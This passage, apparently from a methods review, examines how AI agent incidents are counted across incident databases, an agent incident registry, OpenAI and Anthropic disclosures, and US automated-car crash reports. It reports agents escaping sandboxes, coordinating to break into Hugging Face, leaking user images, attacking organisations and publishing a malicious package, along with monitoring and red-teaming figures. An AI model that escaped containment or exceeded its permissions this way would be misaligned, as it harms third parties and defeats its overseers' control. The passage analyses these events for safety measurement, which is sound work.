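Two authors then checked the candidates against the original news reports and rejected 255. They rejected 135 because the subject was not an agent, 52 because the agent had caused no actual failure or harm, and 68 because the problem had not arisen between the agent and the people using or encountering it. The 135 also include speculative systems, marketing claims and research findings with no deployed product, so fewer than 135 were real products rejected for lack of agency.

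On a test set of 50 candidates, the two authors reached a kappa of 0.85. This does not show that people recognise agents more reliably than language models do, because the authors had helped write the rules, their broad definition excluded fewer borderline systems, and the search had already selected for products that met that definition.

The 695 remaining incidents are varied. In one, an image generator lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot. In another, Apple's notification summaries announced the winner of a darts final before it was played. A third is a fatal 2016 crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. Telukunta and colleagues would probably reject the first two as single outputs, and they exclude vehicles. Both teams' definitions would cover a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds.

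Wang and colleagues placed 453 of the incidents in their low-autonomy band and 242 in the high-autonomy band, where the agent took the lead and people only delegated, approved or observed. If they had required high autonomy for inclusion, they would have counted 242 incidents from the same evidence.

### How many incidents the broad search missed

The three search routes left 2,775 records outside the list of candidates. Wang and colleagues drew a random sample of 280 from these, applied the same rules and found 23 that qualified, or 8.2%. If that share holds for the rest, the search missed about 228 incidents:

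23 ÷ 280 × 2,775 ≈ 228

The estimate of 228 missed incidents is imprecise because it depends on only 23 cases. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 150 to 330. Adding 228 to the 695 incidents the search found gives a total of about 923 qualifying incidents, of which the search found 75%. That share would be 82% at the low end of the interval and 68% at the high end.

The team took the sample to see whether the missed incidents contained kinds of failure it had not yet described. It found none, so the omissions have little effect on the paper's list of failure types. They matter much more to anyone who uses 695 as a total, because the 8% rate applies to a group almost three times the size of the candidate list.

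Incident titles make such omissions likely. AIAAIC lists the Replit incident as "AI coding assistant deletes company database", so a title search for "agent" or "bot" would miss it. A researcher would find it only through the product's name or a tag. All three methods could miss an incident that involves a lesser-known product and has no tag.

The count also depends on the database. Wang and colleagues compared 20 AIAAIC incidents and 16 AIID incidents whose titles contained the word "agent". Only six of the 30 distinct incidents appeared in both groups, an overlap of 20%. The true overlap may be higher, because an event can be in both databases with "agent" in only one of the titles.

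The team found only 29 duplicates among the 979 candidates, about 3% of the distinct incidents. The databases may overlap even less for events that nobody labelled as agent incidents. The comparison of titles and descriptions may also have missed some matching pairs, in which case the 695 includes some events twice. Duplicates among the 2,775 other records would inflate the estimate of 228 in the same way.

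### Where the difference between 62 and 695 comes from

The larger total is 11 times the smaller. Breaking down the difference exactly would require applying both sets of rules to the same records, but the published figures allow a rough breakdown. The table starts with Wang and colleagues' total and changes one thing at a time until it reaches Telukunta and colleagues' total.

| Step | Incidents | Effect on the total |
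|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' collection | 695 | |
| Use AIID only | about 226 | divided by 3.1 |
| Require high autonomy | about 79 | divided by 2.9 |
| Apply Telukunta and colleagues' other rules and their own search | 35 | divided by 2.2 |
| Add post-mortems, disclosures and the MIT record | 62 | multiplied by 1.8 |

The figures of 226 and 79 are estimates. AIID supplied 309 of the 950 candidates, and about 226 of those would have passed screening at the average rate of 73%. If 35% of the 226 involved high autonomy, as in the whole collection, that gives 79. The figures of 35 and 62 are Telukunta and colleagues' own counts.

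The definition appears to matter most. Requiring high autonomy divides the total by about 2.9. Differences in sources have a net effect of about 1.7, because Telukunta and colleagues did not use AIAAIC but added 27 incidents from other sources. The remaining factor of 2.2 comes partly from evidence rules, such as requiring an account of how the failure happened, and partly from the definition, which excludes vehicles and requires planning and tools. If all of the 2.2 came from the definition, the definition would account for a factor of about 6.5 in total.

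The high-autonomy band only roughly matches the set of systems that plan and execute tools. It includes the Autopilot crash, which Telukunta and colleagues exclude, and it may leave out a tool-using agent whose user was involved at every step. Telukunta and colleagues are more permissive about harm, since they accept demonstrated exploits, while Wang and colleagues require an actual failure or harm.

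The autonomy requirement's share of the 633-incident gap depends on the order of the steps. Requiring high autonomy first removes 453 incidents from the full collection, or 72% of the gap. Setting AIAAIC aside first leaves only about 147 for the autonomy requirement to remove, or 23%. Both percentages are correct, but only the factor of 2.9 is the same in either order.

These figures all use the published total of 695. Adding the estimated 228 missed incidents would make the broad total about 15 times the narrow one. Telukunta and colleagues do not report a similar check, so nobody knows how many incidents a complete search under their rules would have found.

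## Whether harm rises with autonomy: the Agent Incident Registry

An agent that finishes a task before anyone checks it seems likely to do more harm than one that stops to ask. Testing this requires incident records that grade both autonomy and harm. Kumar and colleagues coded both in the Agent Incident Registry, which they described in September 2026. In their main set of 336 records, the share with realized harm is 8% for the least autonomous systems and 54% for the most autonomous. Most of this difference comes from how the events became public, so it is not strong evidence that autonomy is dangerous.

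### How an event becomes a record

The team searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, companies' and researchers' disclosures, court filings and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026. Every record needed a retrievable source and a sentence quoted from it. The team excluded another 52 leads from all statistics because they lacked such a source.

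The Agent Incident Registry uses a broad definition of an agent. Its home page lists systems that "call tools, browse, write code, drive, or act with delegated authority", so self-driving cars and robots qualify. The team excluded deepfakes, audits of biased output, and jailbreaks that only make a model produce forbidden text. A malware campaign with thousands of victims counts as one record, as does a single flaw that nobody exploited.

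Kumar and colleagues coded four things that matter here:

- Who acted. In 380 records the agent did. In 69 the AI system was the target, in 36 a person acted on its output, and in 2 a researcher only drew out a response.
- How the event became public. "In the wild" means that someone observed a real attack or attempt. A "safety failure" had no attacker. In a "responsible disclosure" someone reported a flaw in a product, and in a "research demonstration" researchers showed what an attack could do.
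- How autonomous the system was in the event. The levels are assistant, approval-gated copilot (a person must confirm a consequential step), semi-autonomous and fully autonomous.
- Whether a real party suffered a real consequence.

The autonomy label depends on what the system did during the incident, not on how it was marketed. Replit's agent counts as semi-autonomous because it ran several consequential commands without approval, but within a task that a user had given it. The Remoteli bot counts as fully autonomous because it chose and published posts in a continuous loop with no person checking them.

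The rule about consequences separates realized harm from demonstrated capability. An attack that works against a live product is only a demonstration if it affects nobody else. Before the Agent Incident Registry existed, CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* had distinguished harm that occurred from harm that may occur. The registry describes the separation as its defining discipline and adds that most public lists mix the two, "and once mixed the counts mean nothing". People who send in a case through its *Submit an incident* page have to say which of the two it was.

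A demonstration can cause actual harm. In one 2026 research project, the attackers' code ran on the machines of 16 users who had not consented, and Kumar and colleagues coded the harm as realized. Conversely, 18 of the 110 events in the wild harmed nobody, as far as the sources show.

### Four harmful shares from one registry

The share of records with realized harm depends on which records the analyst includes.

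| Records included | Total | With realized harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI systems that acted | 336 | 81 | 24% |
| All systems that acted | 380 | 124 | 33% |
| All generative AI systems, whoever acted | 441 | 140 | 32% |
| Full catalog | 487 | 184 | 38% |

Expanding the definition of "agent" to include self-driving cars and robots adds only 13% more records but raises the share involving harm from 24% to 33%, because 43 of the 44 added records involved harm.

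The rise from 24% to 32% has a different cause, the addition of 105 records in which a generative system was involved but did not act. Of those, 59 involve harm. Across the full catalog, the share of records involving harm is highest when a person acted on the system's output, at 31 of 36 records (86%). This is probably because bad advice becomes a public incident mainly when someone follows it and is harmed as a result, so the shares do not show that letting an agent act is safer than following its advice.

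Deciding who acted often takes judgement. An assistant that fetches a web address counts as having acted if no person chose to make that request, but many cases are less clear, and Kumar and colleagues marked 113 records as debatable. They decided that the agent acted in 380 records, 65 of which are debatable. Leaving out those 65 barely changes the result, with 100 harmful records out of 315, or 32%. Reassigning all 113 debatable records to make the harmful share as low as possible gives 27%, and reassigning them to make it as high as possible gives 42%. The low figure is correct only if no agent acted in any debatable harmful event and one acted in every debatable harmless event. Both extremes are unlikely, but they show how far the share could move even if everyone agreed on who was hurt.

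One researcher, Johann Rehberger, also has a large effect. Embrace the Red, a website that publishes his work, supplied 75 of the 336 main records, and none of those 75 involved harm. In August 2025 he released one report a day on flaws in products such as ChatGPT, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, according to Willison's *The Summer of Johann* (2025). Vendors had already fixed many of the flaws, according to Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025).

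The harmful share rises from 24% to 31% without one researcher's 75 records, and to 40% without the ten largest sources. A second researcher with the same output would lower it from 24% to about 20%, with no change in the amount of harm agents did. The Agent Incident Registry warns that "counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked".

This dependence also makes the 24% less precise than it looks. A standard 95% interval, which treats the records as independent, runs from 20% to 29%. When Kumar and colleagues resampled whole websites instead of single records, the interval widened to between 15% and 38%.

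### Autonomy and the route to publication

The table below divides the 336 main records by autonomy level and by how the event became public. Each cell gives the number with realized harm out of the total.

| | Assistant | Approval-gated copilot | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 24 of 35 | 17 of 17 |
| Safety failure | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 16 of 17 | 13 of 16 |
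| Responsible disclosure | 1 of 57 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 74 | 1 of 20 |
| Research demonstration | 0 of 19 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 43 | 1 of 6 |
| All 336 records | 7 of 83 (8%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 40 of 169 (24%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |

The steep rise with autonomy in the bottom row comes from a change in the mix of records. Of the 83 assistant records, 76 are disclosures or demonstrations, and only one of those involved harm. Disclosures and demonstrations make up less than half of the fully autonomous records. The remaining records at every level are attacks and failures in real use, and most of them involved harm: 6 of 7 for assistants, both for approval-gated copilots, 40 of 52 for semi-autonomous systems and 30 of 33 for fully autonomous ones.

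The route to publication is a confounder. It is related to both autonomy and harm, so it can make the two rise together even if autonomy has no effect on harm. The share of records that come from real use is 8%, 8%, 31% and 56% across the four autonomy levels, close to the pattern of harm.

Few assistant records come from real use, probably for two reasons. Security researchers test popular assistants heavily and publish what they find. The data also include only cases in which the system acted, so they exclude cases in which a person followed an assistant's bad advice, which is a common way for assistants to do harm.

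Kumar and colleagues adjusted for the route to publication with a method called direct standardization, which asks what the harmful share would be at each autonomy level if every level had the same mix of routes:

adjusted share = sum over the four routes of (route's share of all records × harmful share for that route at this level)

After adjustment, the shares no longer rise steadily with autonomy. They are 42% for assistants, 41% for approval-gated copilots, 34% for semi-autonomous systems and 45% for fully autonomous ones. However, the adjusted shares use the full catalog of 487 records, while the crude shares of 8%, 8%, 24% and 54% use the main 336, so the two sets are not directly comparable.

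The table has enough detail to apply the same method to the 336 records. Of these, 17% became public as events in the wild, 11% as safety failures, 49% as responsible disclosures and 23% as research demonstrations. For assistants the calculation is:

(0.17 × 2/3) + (0.11 × 4/4) + (0.49 × 1/57) + (0.23 × 0/19) ≈ 0.23

| Harmful share | Assistant | Approval-gated copilot | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
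|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude, 336 records | 8% | 8% | 24% | 54% |
| Adjusted, 336 records | 23% | 28% | 22% | 32% |
| Adjusted, full catalog | 42% | 41% | 34% | 45% |

On the same 336 records, the adjustment shrinks the gap between the highest and lowest levels from 46 percentage points to 10. The full-catalog figures are higher throughout mainly because events from real use make up 41% of the full catalog but only 28% of the main set.

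Fully autonomous systems still have the highest share after both adjustments, but that lead is uncertain because it depends on few records. In the main set, two harmful records among their disclosures and demonstrations account for 6 of the 32 percentage points in their share. The figure for approval-gated systems is even less reliable because it depends on one event in the wild and one safety failure. If the event in the wild had ended harmlessly, the figure would have been 11% instead of 28%. Kumar and colleagues say the cells are too small for a precise adjusted estimate.

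A more serious problem is that the adjustment can hide a real effect of autonomy, because the way a record became public nearly determines whether it involves harm. Of the 487 records, 459 are either harmful events from real use or harmless disclosures or demonstrations. A failure without an attacker usually becomes public because it hurt someone. If full autonomy made agents ten times as likely to cause accidents, the registry would probably gain many more safety failures by fully autonomous agents. But nearly all safety failures in the registry are harmful at every level of autonomy, so the adjusted shares would hardly change. The crude figures can also mislead, by showing an effect that does not exist. Kumar and colleagues describe the adjustment as a check on the makeup of the collection, not as a causal analysis.

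### Why neither set of figures measures risk

The registry doesn't record how much each kind of system is used, so neither set of shares is a rate. The main set contains 32 harmful records for fully autonomous systems and 7 for assistants. If these records covered all the harm that occurred, the two kinds would be equally risky per session only if people ran about 4.6 times as many fully autonomous sessions as assistant sessions. People probably use assistants far more than that ratio implies, which would make fully autonomous agents look riskier per session. But nobody knows how many harmful events of either kind went unreported, and a spectacular failure by an unsupervised agent is more likely to be reported. Wang and colleagues similarly warn that differences between autonomy bands in their own data may reflect what journalists chose to cover.

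Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, show that the number of recorded incidents can rise while the rate of harm falls. They studied conversations in which US users sought support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. Matching records in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. Over the same period, the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Relevant conversations tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that were harmful fell by almost half.

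The estimates are rough because Mengesha and colleagues applied figures from OpenAI to other companies' chatbots. Allowing for that uncertainty, their model gave a weight of only 59% to the conclusion that use had grown while harm per use had fallen. Still, they had some evidence about exposure, and the registry has none for any autonomy level. They could not classify trends in cyberattacks or deepfake scams, partly because failed attacks go unreported. The registry has the same problem with its events in the wild.

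Missing successes make it especially hard to judge how well human approval works. If a person refuses a dangerous step, nothing happens and usually nobody publishes a report. The registry has only 25 main records for approval-gated copilots, possibly because approval works, because few people use such systems, or because their failures attract little attention. The records cannot show which explanation is right, because the sources for 390 of the 487 do not describe how any safeguard performed.

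The labels were checked less independently than those in the two earlier collections. One curator made or settled the initial labels, and a second person then reviewed all 487 records. The reviewer could catch mistakes, but saw the existing labels and may have been inclined to accept them. Kumar and colleagues therefore report no Cohen's kappa. Readers cannot tell how often two people working separately would choose the same autonomy level, even though the comparison depends on those levels.

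The team also discloses a commercial interest in the subject. All five authors work for Anaconda, a software company that bought the agent-security firm Enkrypt AI in August 2026. One of them, Sahil Agarwal, co-founded Enkrypt AI, which hosts the registry on its website. In its announcement, Anaconda (2026) told potential customers that the growing autonomy of agents exposes them to new attacks. A steep rise in harm with autonomy would suit that message, yet Kumar and colleagues published the adjustment that flattens the rise and warned against reading either version as a measure of risk. The conflict matters more for decisions that outsiders cannot easily see, such as where to search and which borderline cases to admit. At the September freeze, a planned correction process independent of Anaconda was not yet running.

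The registry is better suited to finding gaps in safety tests, because one well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of failure exists. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests of whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in data their tools return. Every test involves an attacker, so an agent could pass them all and still delete a customer's database during routine work. The registry contains 92 safety failures without an attacker, 87 of which caused actual harm.

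## Incident counts at OpenAI and Anthropic: dozens or tens of thousands

Kumar and colleagues could record only events that someone had made public. AI developers hold the logs of their own agents, so they should be able to count incidents more completely. Yet over ten days in September 2026, published figures for incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic ranged from six to tens of thousands. The figures measure different things, so they mostly do not contradict one another.

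### What each number counted

OpenAI published its first figure after outsiders found a case. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective discovered about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, which it calls the "wiki incident", in the singular. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing cases in which models act against their developers' or users' intentions, along with six reports of "unexpected or concerning model behavior" from the previous six months. The headline of Fried and Sabin (2026), *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, calls these reports incidents.

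*OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported on 25 September that OpenAI had disclosed dozens of incidents. The company's own statements in the article are narrower. OpenAI had identified 53 instances in which agents posted ChatGPT users' images on outside websites, and it had notified dozens of third parties whose sites or services the agents may have affected. Neither figure gives the number of incidents, because one agent could affect several organisations and several agents could affect the same one. The article also gives a count of roughly two dozen incidents as of mid-September, but Reuters got it from a person briefed on the matter.

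A day later, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. This figure came from unnamed sources and covered two companies.

| Count | Who gave it | What adds one |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | OpenAI, 16 September | A published report on a model's behaviour |
| About 24 | A person briefed on OpenAI's review, mid-September | An incident of agents behaving in undesirable ways |
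| 53 | OpenAI, 25 September | An instance of a user's image posted online |
| Dozens | OpenAI, 25 September | A third party notified |
| Tens of thousands | Axios's sources, 26 September | An episode with a step that outside evaluators would consider problematic |

OpenAI said it was notifying organisations as it verified cases "that meet our disclosure criteria". Its smaller figures therefore count cases that had passed a review, while its largest figure includes cases still under investigation. The disclosure criteria are OpenAI's own and are separate from the reporting thresholds in state law.

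### Tests, attempts and harm

The largest count combines internal testing with real-world events, and some events belong to both. The user images came from OpenAI's internal training and testing systems but ended up on public websites. An analyst who classified incidents by where the agents were running would exclude that leak from a count of real-world incidents, while one who classified them by whom the agents affected would include it.

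The total also includes unsuccessful attempts to get past restrictions. Some of the episodes happened during work similar to red-teaming, in which staff try to make a model misbehave. Staff running such a test may be looking for escape attempts, which would be surprising during routine coding.

Automated monitoring adds another possible unit, the alert. AINews reported that OpenAI's monitor had reviewed tens of millions of records of internal coding work over about five months. Around 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate red-teaming, and none triggered the highest level. *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's guide for developers, explains that a flag means someone should review the agent's actions, so an alert is not a confirmed incident. The guide adds that monitoring can also miss problems.

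Most of the tens of thousands of episodes caused no known real-world harm. Under the OECD definition, those would be hazards at most, and many contained tests would probably not qualify even as that. Harm is also hard to judge in some of the confirmed cases. OpenAI declined to say whether the 53 images were AI-generated or identified real people, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*.

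The choice of unit alone can greatly change an incident total. On the day OpenAI disclosed the leak of 53 images, Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users*, also described a report that OpenAI's agents had created nearly a million links containing encoded information. Counting each link as an incident would make every other figure in the table negligible, while counting the links as one pattern of behaviour would add only one incident.

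### The Hugging Face breach: one incident or hundreds

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on difficult cybersecurity tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to reach the internet and exchange messages. While looking for answers to the test, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the OECD monitor's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) both count all of this as one incident. Other units give much larger totals. The figures below for actions and recorded events come from Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and the number of agents comes from Mills.

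| Unit | Count |
|---|---|
| Campaign | 1 |
| Organisations whose systems the agents entered | 3 (OpenAI, Hugging Face and a customer of the cloud platform Modal) |
| Steps in OpenAI's timeline | 16 |
| Hugging Face servers on which the agents ran code | Dozens |
| Agents that coordinated | Hundreds |
| Events that Hugging Face reconstructed | More than 17,000 |
| Automated actions | Tens of thousands |

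The number of actions in this single breach is about equal to the total Mills reported for two companies. But Mills describes that total as a number of incidents, so the similarity does not mean the breach accounts for it.

Counting the campaign as one incident suits a record of harm, because Hugging Face suffered one connected intrusion. But that count doesn't show how many agents took part, which matters for estimating how readily a model joins in. Counting the hundreds of agents separately would overstate the number of independent decisions to attack, because the agents shared discoveries and adopted goals from one another. A count of every agent that encountered the message board would also include among the attackers some that read the messages and refused to join, including one that reasoned that the activity was "clearly unethical".

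Investigation can lower an incident count as well as raise it, because events recorded separately may turn out to be connected. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, after heavy agent activity had caused an outage in an internal service, but responders did not yet understand its wider significance. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July. Until then, a careful analyst would have recorded two unrelated events at two companies, which OpenAI now describes as a single chain.

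The breach also depended heavily on the choice of tasks. The test had 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. A task from the unsolved group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the others:

(93% ÷ 198) ÷ (7% ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Agents that could not solve a task legitimately had more reason to look for other ways to solve it, so a developer who adds unsolvable tasks to a test should expect more incidents from the same model.

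### Anthropic's count of its own runs

After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found three incidents involving six runs. Claude attacked the same organisation in four of those runs, which count as one incident. Another was a single run in which Claude published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic grouped events by test scenario, so the total did not depend on the number of runs or affected systems.

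Anthropic later found a fourth incident in transcripts that its first search had missed, and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents, involving seven runs. The wider search can be reported as 9.2 million flags, seven runs or four incidents.

The wider search also makes the rate look about 2,600 times lower. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 21 per million, while four in 481 million is about 0.008 per million. The rate fell because the second search added many types of transcript in which such an incident could hardly have happened, not because Claude had become safer. The first search covered runs in which Anthropic believed internet access was possible. Its total is closer to the number of runs in which an incident could have happened, though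 it left out the transcripts containing the fourth incident.

Anthropic's total of four is compatible with the tens of thousands because it includes only cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems. The wider search found no other cases "of similar or worse severity", but thousands of failed attempts or milder violations could have occurred without being counted.

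The count of four also excludes an incident in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Including this case adds only one incident, for a total of five, but more than doubles the number of runs, from 7 to 16.

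### What a rate of 1.5% means

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 offers a rate instead of a total. As Mills reported in *Scoop*, the model tried to escape its sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, in 1.5% of runs of one test. If a developer ran that test 200,000 times and the rate held, it would record 3,000 attempts:

0.015 × 200,000 = 3,000

Mills's sources said that Anthropic and other companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a small percentage could produce tens of thousands of incidents. This is plausible, but at a rate of 1.5%, reaching 20,000 attempts would take about 1.3 million runs of this one test. A total in the tens of thousands probably includes other kinds of misbehaviour, or comes from tests with higher rates or far more runs.

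Other tests have higher rates. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that gives agents routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and places something useful outside. Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases. The next table applies several published rates to 200,000 runs. For OpenAI's alerts, it assumes that "tens of millions" of records means at least 20 million.

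| What the rate measures | Rate | Over 200,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models reaching outside a weakened sandbox (O’Rahilly and Kaviani) | 20% to 33% | 40,000 to 67,000 |
| Mythos 5 affecting real parties in the UK institute's tests (Anthropic) | 21% | About 42,000 |
| Opus 5.5 attempting to escape (Mills) | 1.5% | 3,000 |
| Moderate alerts in OpenAI's internal coding work (AINews) | At most 0.005% | At most 10 |
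| Claude gaining unauthorised access in Anthropic's first review (Anthropic) | 0.004% | About 9 |

The rows show that 200,000 runs could produce nine incidents or 67,000, depending on what the runs contain and what counts as one incident. They cannot be used to rank the companies, because they involve different models and behaviours.

None of the test rates applies to ordinary use. Anthropic emphasised that the 1.5% came from adversarial experiments in which the model could not solve the task without escaping. Most everyday tasks have a legitimate solution, or the agent can report that it failed. The 1.5% also counts all escape attempts, whether or not they succeeded or caused harm. Anthropic ran some of the card's other agent tests without the additional safeguards it uses in its products, and such safeguards can make a large difference. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's production software and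 instructions could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the July test by a factor of more than 100. O'Rahilly and Kaviani reduced reaching outside by up to 96% with simple measures that developers can apply at deployment.

### A control problem or a large volume of tests

Some people see the count of tens of thousands as evidence that the companies cannot control their models. Mills wrote that the findings raise questions about whether any leading developer can establish complete control. Others point to the volume of testing, since a developer that searches harder for misbehaviour will find more of it.

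The total cannot settle this, because a change in testing can change the total even if the model stays the same. In an invented example, a developer conducts 200,000 runs, of which 10,000 use a test with a 1.5% rate of escape attempts. The other 190,000 are routine tasks with one attempt per 10,000 runs. The developer records 150 + 19 = 169 attempts. If it doubles the runs of the escape test to 20,000 and still conducts 200,000 in all, it records 300 + 18 = 318. Something like this may already be happening at Anthropic. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the company has added impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents to its alignment tests, and that Opus 5.5 is much less likely than recent models to act outside its boundaries. Recorded incidents could therefore rise while the model improves.

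However, the volume of testing does not explain away the confirmed cases, and these are better evidence of a control problem than the large total. Outside researchers found the wiki posts, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had not noticed its models' intrusions. Anthropic also concedes that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures during limited internal use that the company's existing tests had missed, so tests can understate problems in ordinary work as well as exaggerate them.

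Detection does not guarantee control either. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises press reports of an agent that left its sandbox on 20 September. OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the training run. That delay would not change any of the counts above.

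## Crash reports for automated cars in the United States

Unlike OpenAI, which chose its own criteria for disclosing incidents, companies that build or run automated cars in the United States must follow a federal order. Since 2021, it has required them to report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator. The reporting criteria depend on how much of the driving the car's system is meant to do.

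### The SAE levels

The levels come from SAE International, an engineering standards body. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) adopts them as follows:

- Level 1: the system either steers or controls speed, and the driver does everything else.
- Level 2: the system can do both at once, but the driver must stay fully engaged.
- Level 3: the system does all the driving in some circumstances, and a person must be ready to take over when it asks.
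- Level 4: the system does all the driving in certain circumstances, and nobody needs to be ready.
- Level 5: the system can drive anywhere, at any time.

Level 0 means no automation. NHTSA calls Levels 1 and 2 driver assistance and Levels 3 to 5 automated driving. Level 3 cars are very rare and Level 5 cars do not exist yet, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. US statistics therefore mostly compare Level 2 cars that people own with Level 4 robotaxis that companies run.

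The line between Levels 2 and 3 depends on what the person must do as well as what the car can do. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can steer, brake and accelerate, but it counts as driver assistance because the driver has to supervise it. NHTSA also classes a prototype as automated driving if its developer intends it to become an automated driving system, even with a safety driver at the wheel. Two cars could therefore make the same trip, each with a person watching the road, and be classed differently because their makers have different plans for them.

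### Which crashes companies must report

The order applies to 106 named manufacturers, developers and operators, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. Private owners do not have to report crashes. NHTSA has amended the order three times. The first amendment, in August 2021, only changed how companies file reports. The second took effect in May 2023. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) lists a five-day deadline for less serious crashes and a new definition of "engaged" among its main changes. The third, in force since 16 June 2025, changed which crashes companies must report. In 2026, after considering 14 public comments, NHTSA decided to keep the order in that form and asked for approval to extend it for three years.

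For Level 2 cars, companies now report a crash only if it killed someone, sent someone to hospital, struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or set off an airbag. For automated driving, they must also report any crash after which a vehicle needed towing. A crash that only damaged property must be reported if the damage exceeded $1,000, or if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or struck something.

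| Crash | Level 2, before June 2025 | Level 2, since then | Automated driving, before June 2025 | Automated driving, since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A passenger goes to hospital | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A tow truck removes the car; no injury or airbag | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The car backs into a post, causing $400 of damage | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Another car bumps into it from behind, causing $400 of damage | No | No | Yes | No |

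The federal count includes a robotaxi that scrapes a post but not a Tesla that does the same under Full Self-Driving. The totals for the two classes of system therefore cannot show which crashes more. Each series also has a break in June 2025, when some crashes stopped being counted even though the cars had not changed.

A system counts as engaged if it was in use at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. A failed attempt to switch it on also counts. The 30-second window keeps a crash in the data when a system hands back control just before impact. In October 2021, a test car run by the robotaxi developer Pony.ai hit a road divider and a sign within 2.5 seconds of its automated system shutting down, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Small rounding errors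 had caused the shutdown. A rule that required the system to be on at impact would have excluded this crash, even though the system's own failure caused it.

The 30-second rule also includes crashes that the system did not cause. At 60 miles an hour, a car covers half a mile in 30 seconds, which is long enough for a driver to switch the system off and then make an unrelated mistake. The order counts crashes by whether the system was involved and leaves the cause for later investigation. Under a similar rule, the disagreement between Amazon and the Financial Times's sources over why Kiro deleted its environment would not have affected the count.

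### Current totals

When NHTSA first released the data, in 2022, it had reports of 367 crashes involving driver assistance and 130 involving automated driving, according to the Boston television station WHDH. Tesla accounted for 273 (74%) of the driver-assistance crashes, and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, for 62 (48%) of the automated-driving crashes. If the two groups were combined, Tesla would account for 55% of the crashes and Waymo for 12%.

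The automated-driving total has since grown to 2,450 distinct incidents, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026). The California State Assembly counts 927 incidents reported in the 12 months before June 2026. It also counts 218 crashes with injuries since 2021, seven of them serious, and two deaths.

Separate teams get similar totals from these files. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, reports 1,493 unique crashes, and a companion NHTSA presentation by Espeland (2026) dates them from July 2021 to June 2025. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026) uses reports from the same four years and keeps 1,477 after removing duplicates and unusable records. The totals are this close partly by luck, since the teams applied different filters. Still, they differ by about 1%, whereas Wang and colleagues counted 11 times as many agent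 incidents as Telukunta and colleagues. Analysts of the crash data have much less to decide because a written rule defines which crashes must be reported and the reports use a standard form.

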